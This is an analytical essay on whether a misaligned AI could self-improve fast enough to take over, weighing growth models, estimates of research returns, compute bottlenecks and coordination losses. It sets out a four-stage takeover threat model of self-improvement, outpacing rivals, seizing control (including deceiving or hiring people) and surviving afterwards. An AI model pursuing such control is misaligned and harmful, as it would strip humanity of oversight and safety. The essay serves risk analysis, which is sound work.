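# Resource and coordination limits on rapid AI self-improvement in takeover scenarios

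## What a fast takeover scenario assumes about resources and rivals

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world's important decisions against the will of humans, and a takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how that could happen. In the best-known kind, a single misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject) improves itself within months, outpaces every competitor and takes control. In the worst versions, humanity then dies out. For this to happen, the system needs enough chips and electricity, and no rival company, government or AI system can be strong enough to stop it. People who expect a fast takeover think these conditions are easy to meet, while their critics think the physical economy or competition would hold the system back.

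### Good's argument

In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip humans before long and at some stage to take control, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writings. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Today this is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better.

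Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises do not establish how quickly the research gets harder, and his conclusion does not follow if it gets harder faster than the researchers improve. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of machine works twice as fast as the one before and that the first step takes a year. If every step needs three times as much work as the last, the second step takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though each machine is a better designer than its predecessor. If every step needs only one and a half times as much work, the second takes nine months, the third less than seven, and the whole infinite series fits into four years, by which time some limit left out of this calculation would have to intervene.

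Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the second pattern self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or hardware. They note that traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors have looked more like the first pattern, with steady progress requiring ever more research effort. AI differs from agriculture in that its product can do the research, which adds a feedback loop. Whether that loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration has to be measured. Even if improvements do not get harder to find, an AI system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems.

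### How developers make a frontier model

"Designing a better machine" consumes computing power. When a company develops a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, researchers propose changes to the model's structure, data or training procedure. They then train trial models to see which changes help, and many do not. The computing power used for this testing is called experimental compute.

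The developer then commits to a final training run, which uses training compute. During pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text while software adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. During post-training, which follows, the model practises on examples and tasks. Often a program checks its answers to mathematics or coding problems, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. Running the finished model takes inference compute, whether the model is answering a customer or writing code for its own successor.

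Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs, the best-known part of AI development, took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while about 90% went to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a public product. They found no public figures for the inference compute spent on research, although automated researchers would run on inference compute. Largely the same chips can serve all three uses, so a developer that runs a million copies of a model as researchers has fewer chips left for those researchers' experiments.

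AI development also requires labour, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) divides into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). AI systems have taken over much of the engineering. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments and humans directing them. At Anthropic, AI systems now write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress however much the other inputs grow.

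### Three feedback loops

AI can speed up its own development by three routes, and they run at very different speeds.

In the software loop, better AI systems find ways to raise algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. The same chips can then run more capable AI systems, more of them, or both. If this loop alone sustains an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates the scale. Each year for the past five years, algorithmic progress has more than tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run. If three years of such progress happened in one, the number would grow by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), turning 10 million digital workers into about 270 million with no new chips.

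In the chip-design loop, AI systems design better chips, which then run better AI systems. A manufacturer still has to fabricate each new design, and somebody has to install the chips. In the third loop, production, AI systems earn money or do physical work, and the proceeds go into more chips, power stations and factories, and eventually into robots that build all of these. A version of this loop already exists. According to the same article, the computing power of the frontier companies grows three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold.

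The software loop is the fastest because an improved algorithm can run on existing machines as soon as it is finished. Experiments and training runs still take time, and 80,000 Hours reports that few people now find an overnight explosion plausible. How fast people think a takeover could come often depends on which loop they expect to matter most. Those who put most weight on software expect an explosion lasting three to twelve months, while those who put most weight on chips and robots expect a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years.

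### The four stages and their inputs

In a takeover scenario, an AI system must first improve itself, get ahead of its rivals, seize control, and keep itself running afterwards. Each stage uses different resources and depends on different opponents being absent or failing.

| Stage | Inputs | Opposition that must be absent or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Research labour, human or automated; experimental, training and inference compute; data; money and electricity to run the chips | Staff or regulators who notice and stop the research |
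| Lead over rivals | The same inputs, in larger amounts or better used than anyone else's; secrecy; time | Competitors who copy, steal or rediscover the advances |
| Seizure of control | Inference compute; money; access to networks, institutions and weapons; physical labour, whether hired, deceived or robotic | Governments, companies and rival AI systems |
| Survival afterwards | A continuing supply of chips, spare parts, electricity and raw materials; factories; physical labour | Survivors who can sabotage the supplies |

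The second stage, unlike the others, depends on how the front-runner compares with its rivals. A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the front-runner's current capability, so a shortage that slows everyone equally does little to shrink it. The scenario also requires a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in capability large enough to let its holder take control against all opposition. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one project could ever get that far ahead.

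At the last stage, takeover and extinction have different requirements. An AI system can rule while people still run the mines and power stations, but if it kills them it needs self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems and their machines to maintain and reproduce themselves without human work. Some critics say that killing humanity without self-sufficiency would be suicide.

### The charge of overlooked dependencies

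Critics say that fast takeover scenarios ignore the inputs they would require. In December 2026, Richard Socher responded to the fear that robot factories will turn out endless robots by asking, "Have you heard of this thing called the supply chain?" He told a conference audience that even such a factory would need supplies, and that self-improving AI would still need compute (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*). Socher runs Recursive, a company worth $4.65 billion on the promise of automating AI research, so he has a strong incentive to find the process safe. His point about supplies is still sound for the production loop and for survival after a takeover. It is a much weaker objection to the software loop, which runs on chips that are already installed.

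In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) challenges the software loop directly, pointing to a different missing input. Salvaggio questions the "self" in self-improvement and argues that a loop with no outside input behaves like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. To improve, a system needs a signal that distinguishes better from worse, and varied material to work on. Automatic checking provides the signal in mathematics and coding, where recent gains have been large, but those gains don't show that models are advancing in the other skills that research takes. Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment in which AI agents tackled questions from unpublished research papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research, and they kept pursuing approaches that had obviously stopped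 being productive.

That is good evidence about the agents in the experiment and weaker evidence about their successors. Anthropic's Favaro and Clark agree that large gaps remain in choosing goals, but suggest that research taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. They add a reply that does not depend on this guess. If humans supply only the direction and machines do the rest, each human steers far more work than before, and research speeds up anyway. Human judgment would then limit the pace without stopping the process. (Anthropic sells the systems in question, so its optimism about them deserves the same discount as Socher's.)

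Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for slow progress a year and a half earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from product development and adoption, and find speed limits at every step. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better technology allows more driving and more driving yields better data, but that loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to raise factory productivity, because owners had to redesign whole factories around it.

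Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they argue that capability turns into power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, only if people let it. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If true, this would rule out a method often assumed in the third stage.

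I think this bears less on the first stage of a takeover than it might seem to. According to the essay, its argument about adoption holds however fast AI methods advance, so it gives no reason to think that they will advance slowly.

Adoption also concerns willing users, such as a hospital that must retrain its staff. A system breaking into a network does not have to wait for anyone to change how they work. Slow adoption still limits the robots, automated factories and official powers a misaligned system could use, so it matters most for seizure and survival. The essay leaves out military AI, one of the more obvious routes to control. Its remarks on the pace of research are shorter: hardware and cost have held the field back before, researchers herd around popular ideas, and AI research will more likely be automated gradually than all at once.

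Careful writers on the other side also consider the inputs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce that builds their successors, and notes that limits on compute and data could slow it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds energy, hardware, the pace of experiments and human decisions, and notes that a feedback loop does not by itself imply any particular law of growth. Favaro and Clark allow that chip fabrication or the expansion of the power grid could turn out to be the binding constraint, though they think a stall is unlikely. The disagreement is over how much of each input a stage needs, how much already exists, how quickly more can arrive, and what could replace it.

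### What a constraint can do

A missing input can block a stage of a takeover scenario, for example if each research step needs so much more work than the last that no acceleration sustains itself. It can also merely delay a stage, for example if the system must wait two years for new data centres. A delay matters mainly if rivals or regulators use the time.

Third, a constraint can change who carries out the stage. If there are no capable robots, a system with money can hire people. If only a handful of companies can afford frontier training, a misaligned system is unlikely to emerge from a small independent project, but it may well emerge inside one of those companies, where the chips already are, and face few rivals outside. The high cost of AI, which critics cite as a safeguard, can therefore make the second stage easier.

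Critics tend to show that a scenario needs some input and then treat the input as unavailable. Defenders tend to answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way, which no evidence could contradict. More specific questions avoid both habits. Those about resources come first here, and those about rivals after them:

1. On the chips that already exist, does each improvement in AI research make the next one come sooner or later?
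2. Would automated researchers run short of computing power for their experiments?
3. How strong is the feedback from AI to AI research in actual measurements?
4. If the scenario needs more money, chips and electricity, how fast can anyone add them?
5. Could AI systems keep themselves and their machines running without human workers and supply chains?
6. How far ahead of its rivals could one system get, and for how long?
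7. Would rival AI systems restrain a misaligned one, or join it?
8. Would trade and law make a takeover cost the system more than it gains?

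## Can automated research keep speeding itself up on fixed hardware?

Each improvement in algorithms lets the same hardware run more automated researchers, but the easiest improvements are found first. In economists' standard model of these two effects, the outcome depends on one number, the return to research (r), which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

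### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe technological progress in a world where ideas get harder to find. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it is:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k only sets the scale. λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice λ is lower, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate a fixed team can achieve by about 30%.

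While humans do the research, efficiency (A) grows at a constant rate only if R^λ, where R is research effort, rises exactly as fast as A^β. Each doubling of effort then produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. Researchers can estimate this ratio, called r, from historical records without knowing λ or β separately.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

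growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, progress speeds up as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Here are three cases with β = 0.5, with the total times as multiples of the first doubling's duration:

| r | λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | Time for unlimited doublings |
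|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 10 | no finite time |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 14 | no finite time |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to a finite total, as in the four-year series that illustrated Good's argument. At r = 0.8, progress keeps slowing but never stops completely.

A takeover scenario needs only some finite gain before rivals or regulators react, and a fast start can produce it even while progress is slowing. The tendency on both sides to treat r = 1 as the border between an explosion and safety is therefore a mistake. By the fourth column's figures, if the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain arrives after seven and a half months in the explosive case and after 14 months in the fading one. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies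 the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson calculate a roughly 30-fold gain in just under a year with r at only 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, though this calculation leaves out duplicated work.

### Why the explosive case must end

Even in the explosive case, software progress on fixed hardware must eventually reach a limit. No program will ever make a pocket calculator think as well as a top expert, and r must fall to zero as algorithms approach the best that the hardware allows.

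Nobody knows how far away that ceiling is. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden try to estimate it in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and assume that training the first AI system able to do all AI research will take 10^28. AI would then have to become 10,000 times more efficient to learn as efficiently as people do. It could also surpass the brain, for example through better teaching material and learning rules that biology cannot implement. Allowing for uncertainty in each step, they estimate 6 to 16 further factors of ten, and admit to a fair amount of guesswork. The largest comparable historical gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language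 model. On these numbers, the ceiling would eventually stop an explosion, but too late to be very reassuring.

The time each round of improvement takes is another limit. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the growth model treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. A system designs a change, a training run or test follows, and only then can the better system start work. If no round can take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the year's total stays finite however large the gains per round become. A mathematical singularity would need rounds that shrink towards zero length.

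Eth and Davidson anticipated part of this. If a discovery makes training 30 times as efficient, a developer can use a factor of three to shorten the run and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model, so rounds can get shorter as systems get better. Rounds cannot keep getting shorter forever, and Ord expects an explosive period to end when they reach their minimum length. But his result shows that even with rounds of fixed length, growth can still outpace every exponential curve, which is more than any takeover scenario requires.

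### Estimating r

Estimates of r compare how fast algorithms improved with how fast the research effort behind them grew. Eth and Davidson focus mainly on image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), and 0.8 for computer chess, the only central estimate below 1.

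These figures measure how little computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. They leave out new abilities, and they come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for new abilities and better post-training, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. The final range extends both below and above the threshold.

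Davidson and Houlden later made the corrections one at a time:

| Correction | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training methods add further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Some past algorithms worked only because hardware kept getting bigger (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
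| Returns worsen as software approaches its ceiling (− 0.5 by 2030) | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on the increases in the second and third rows. Without them, the same proportional cuts would lower r to about 0.4. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between estimates of a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. It is unclear how well either estimate applies to automated researchers. Davidson and Houlden treat values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible and estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

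### What the forecast depends on

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens once AI systems can do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Using surveys of researchers and a simple growth model, they estimate that software progress would then run at 10 to 28 times its recent speed. To be cautious, they use a range of 2 to 32 in the simulation, with a median of 8.

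They ran the simulation with many random combinations of these numbers and found a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. They advise against trusting the exact figures.

The first of these forecasts depends mostly on the initial jump in speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and extra computing power the other half, so matching three years of overall progress with software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement. At eight times the usual speed, that takes nine months, even if progress never accelerates further. At their median values the acceleration is mild, with each doubling at first taking only about 3% less time than the one before. A challenge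 to the 60% estimate would therefore best focus on the eightfold jump, which requires complete automation, no pauses for safety checks or legal review, and enough computing power to test the ideas produced by 900 times as much research labour.

The forecast is slower than some older ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) used evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue for an explosion that might last "months or years, or days or seconds" (quoted in Davidson and Houlden). An explosion lasting seconds would require even shorter rounds of design and testing, and nobody has described how a model on present-day hardware could complete a round that fast. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach unless AI moves to a fundamentally different approach.

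### How close the loop is today

All of this concerns a company with no human researchers left. Cunningham and colleagues test the feedback loop as it runs now, with people still doing part of the work. They multiply together the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If the product is above 1, each improvement contributes more than enough to produce the next one, and the acceleration sustains itself.

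They use a value of 1 for the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of research effort has come with about one doubling of efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. One point is a modest step, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute has been associated with about 15 extra points, which is an elasticity of 6.5 in the units of the calculation. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute does. One extra point then takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency and, with a return of 1, about 15% more research effort. So a new model has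 to add about 15% to its developer's research effort for every point it gains, or the next point will take longer than the last.

Nobody has measured that contribution properly, so the economists use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any benefit. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The product of the three terms is then about 0.6, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it would need to keep speeding itself up.

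Every term in this calculation is uncertain. The tripling of efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining. A newer estimate covers all of AI development and is tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, that figure would give a return of about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

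The elasticity of 6.5 may be too high for fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once computing power stopped growing. But this pattern may be because researchers who expect bigger machines every year have little reason to look for algorithms that work well on small ones. If hardware stopped growing, they might start looking.

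The 9% figure rests on engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research takes computing power as well as labour, so making staff faster raises research effort by less than it raises their personal output. Both points suggest that the true figure is below 9%.

But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gains were almost certainly uneven. The economists expect the value of a point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, well above the threshold. The calibration therefore suggests that the loop was probably too weak on average in the recent past, but it is much weaker evidence about next year.

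### Diminishing returns

Sceptics often argue from the general record of research. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find across many fields, and that machine performance has tended to improve slowly even as computing power grew exponentially. He concludes that, without much stronger evidence than proponents have offered, the growth needed for an intelligence explosion is implausible.

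The first argument is correct, and the growth model already includes it as β. Ruling out an explosion requires showing that r is below 1, and estimates for AI fall both above and below 1. Thorstad's argument from slow performance gains depends on the choice of scale. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is stronger, because an r somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6 does not justify confidence in an explosion.

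Using the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is a far bigger gap than the economists' own calculation implies. With their other terms unchanged, a loop that weak would mean that each point on the index had added only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, or about 30% to 60% over all 16 points. That reading is defensible, since engineers' estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, but it covers a period that began when AI barely helped with research. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data are needed.

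He has other arguments, which Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*: AI systems automate only short pieces of the research process, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and progress showed no sign of accelerating. The last argument has held up least well, because by November the evaluator METR was reporting an acceleration at Anthropic and guessing that AI had caused most of it. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the one before, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That again establishes a positive β, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't settle whether r is above 1.

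### Losses when many agents work at once

A more specific worry concerns λ. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, accepts that AI systems will become central to building their successors but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that repetition and waste increase as a developer puts more agents and computing power on a problem.

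In the worked example, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 52% faster at λ = 0.6 but only 32% faster at λ = 0.4. With β at 0.5, that drop in λ lowers r from 1.2 to 0.8, which turns an explosion into a fade. Moderate losses can therefore decide the outcome, at least if r starts out near 1.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks the standard model overstates what large research teams can do in another way. Its λ is fixed, so every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether the company has a hundred researchers or a hundred billion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, then install them, then test them. Only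 a limited number of researchers can do useful work at any moment, and raising that limit takes better tools for dividing up research and recombining the results.

The outcome then depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens later and more gradually. If they sustain only ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, with no further acceleration. On this account, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. All the historical estimates come from human research communities that never grew a thousandfold in a year.

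A new copy of an AI system starts with everything the original knew, needs no training period, and can read the complete records of every other copy's experiments. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together usefully. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Narayanan notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science's collective progress has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI will make this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models end up with similar ideas. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains.

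None of these writers has measured the ceiling. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would be a first estimate of the ceiling, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling moves. Until someone does this at scale, Lambert's view and its opposite are both guesses about how λ behaves far outside the observed range.

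### Narrow and broad acceleration

Even a loop that sustains itself might not produce a system able to take over the world. The growth model only requires AI systems to be good at finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities grow at their usual pace, for example because those capabilities depend on real-world data that better algorithms cannot replace.

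AI research could also speed up in some areas but not others. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts, each using half of the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that part's computing needs to zero, training would still require half as much computing power as before. Other improvements have limited room. If the programs that run calculations on the chips already reach half of the maximum speed, better programs can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress is fast in one area, then stalls when another becomes the bottleneck.

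Lambert sees this problem in current practice. Agents do well at improving a single measure, such as how accurately a model predicts text, but a model that scores better is not always more useful to people. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, and he estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. Smith reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that AI systems overtake the best humans within a few years wherever they can check their answers and practise thousands of times, and that AI research offers the same opportunity.

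Patel's comparison fits the parts of the field that have the clear signal Salvaggio asks for. For example, a trial run can show whether a new training method lowers the error rate. No such signal exists for whether a model will show good judgment in a situation unlike anything in its training, so automated researchers could put a lot of effort into improving the wrong thing.

In a takeover scenario, it matters which other abilities improve along with the narrow ones. Breaking into a computer network resembles programming, because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails and a system can practise endlessly. Winning the trust of a general staff, or secretly running a mining company, offers few chances to practise and slow, ambiguous feedback. Narrow acceleration might therefore produce a system that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at politics. This gap might also close suddenly. Cunningham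 and colleagues note that a narrow system could discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples while already in use, and such an AI would need much less practice to become good at everything else.

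## Does research run short of computing power for experiments?

The growth model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But testing an idea usually requires training a trial model, which takes chips. If a company's automated workforce grows a thousandfold while its stock of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth of the experimental compute that a human colleague had, and most may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

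Good researchers can save computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, using smaller models, and stopping a run as soon as it looks hopeless. The dispute is over how much they can save this way.

### The ceiling on speed

Economists describe two inputs that partly replace each other with the constant-elasticity production function. With L for research labour, K for experimental compute and Y for the pace of research, it is:

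Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α (alpha) sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. Economists often convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input increasingly limits output.

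To find the limit, hold K at 1 and let L grow forever. With a negative ρ, the term L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves Y = α^(1/ρ). If both inputs have equal weight, the ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ):

| σ | ρ | Speed-up with unlimited labour | Speed-up with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 1 | 0 | no ceiling | 30 |

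The last column uses the 900-fold rise in labour at Davidson and Houlden's hypothetical company. Their median assumption of an eightfold jump in speed corresponds to a σ of about 0.8. A small error in σ therefore changes the forecast a great deal.

The ceiling also depends on the weights given to each input. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company minimizing its costs will divide its spending according to how much each input contributes at the margin, so the weights can be inferred from its shares of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling drops from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. Assuming equal weights is convenient, but it probably favors forecasts of an explosion.

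### A number borrowed from factories

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warned that a model driven by labour alone would overstate the case for an explosion if research also depends on experiments. Epoch knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, Epoch argued, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

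In its reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought could not work out where the tenfold figure came from. The figure follows from putting the production function into the growth model. Progress on fixed chips accelerates only while 1% more labour speeds up research by more than 1/r of a per cent, where r is the return to research. With equal weights on labour and compute, 1% more labour initially speeds up research by half a per cent, so acceleration begins only if r is above 2. With r at 3 and ρ at −0.4, labour's effect falls to the threshold of a third of a per cent once the workforce has grown 5.7-fold. Because the workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, acceleration ends after a 5.7-fold improvement in efficiency. Epoch's claim holds for any r up to about 3.5.

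Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 4 to 3 to account for fixed hardware. If compute and staff had been growing at the same pace with equal weights, freezing compute should halve r to 2. Their two remaining corrections, multiplying by 9/16 and then subtracting 0.5, would then give about 0.6 rather than 1.2.

Progress could still be rapid after it stopped accelerating. If σ is 0.71, a company that suddenly had 900 times as much research labour would improve its software nearly five times as fast as before. As the last section explained, matching three years of ordinary AI progress with software alone takes about six years' worth of software improvement. At that speed it would take 15 months, or longer as ideas got harder to find. Showing that σ is below 1 therefore rules out an explosion that feeds itself indefinitely, but not a large jump at the moment of automation.

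### Objections to the factory estimate

Forethought expects compute to constrain AI research less than capital constrains a factory, partly because economists have measured σ only where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the factory figure, but the true ceiling could just as easily be lower as higher.

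Forethought also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over long periods than over short ones. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days, though they would still need to test any new way of doing research. The long-run estimates also come from economies whose capital was growing all along, so they are weak evidence of what people can do with a fixed stock of machines.

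A more persuasive argument is that factory studies count only how many people a plant employs, while automated researchers might also be smarter and faster than the people they replace. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it is plausible that better researchers would speed up progress, since choosing the right experiment saves the computing power that the wrong ones would have used.

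Forethought's estimate of ρ, between −0.2 and 0, rests mainly on a judgement about the maximum speed-up from unlimited labour. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with such labour, the author finds a maximum below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold doubtful, but admits that critics can disagree. The range for ρ also covers very different outcomes. With 100,000 times as much labour, ρ = −0.2 gives a 20-fold speed-up and ρ = 0 gives more than 300-fold. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000 within a year.

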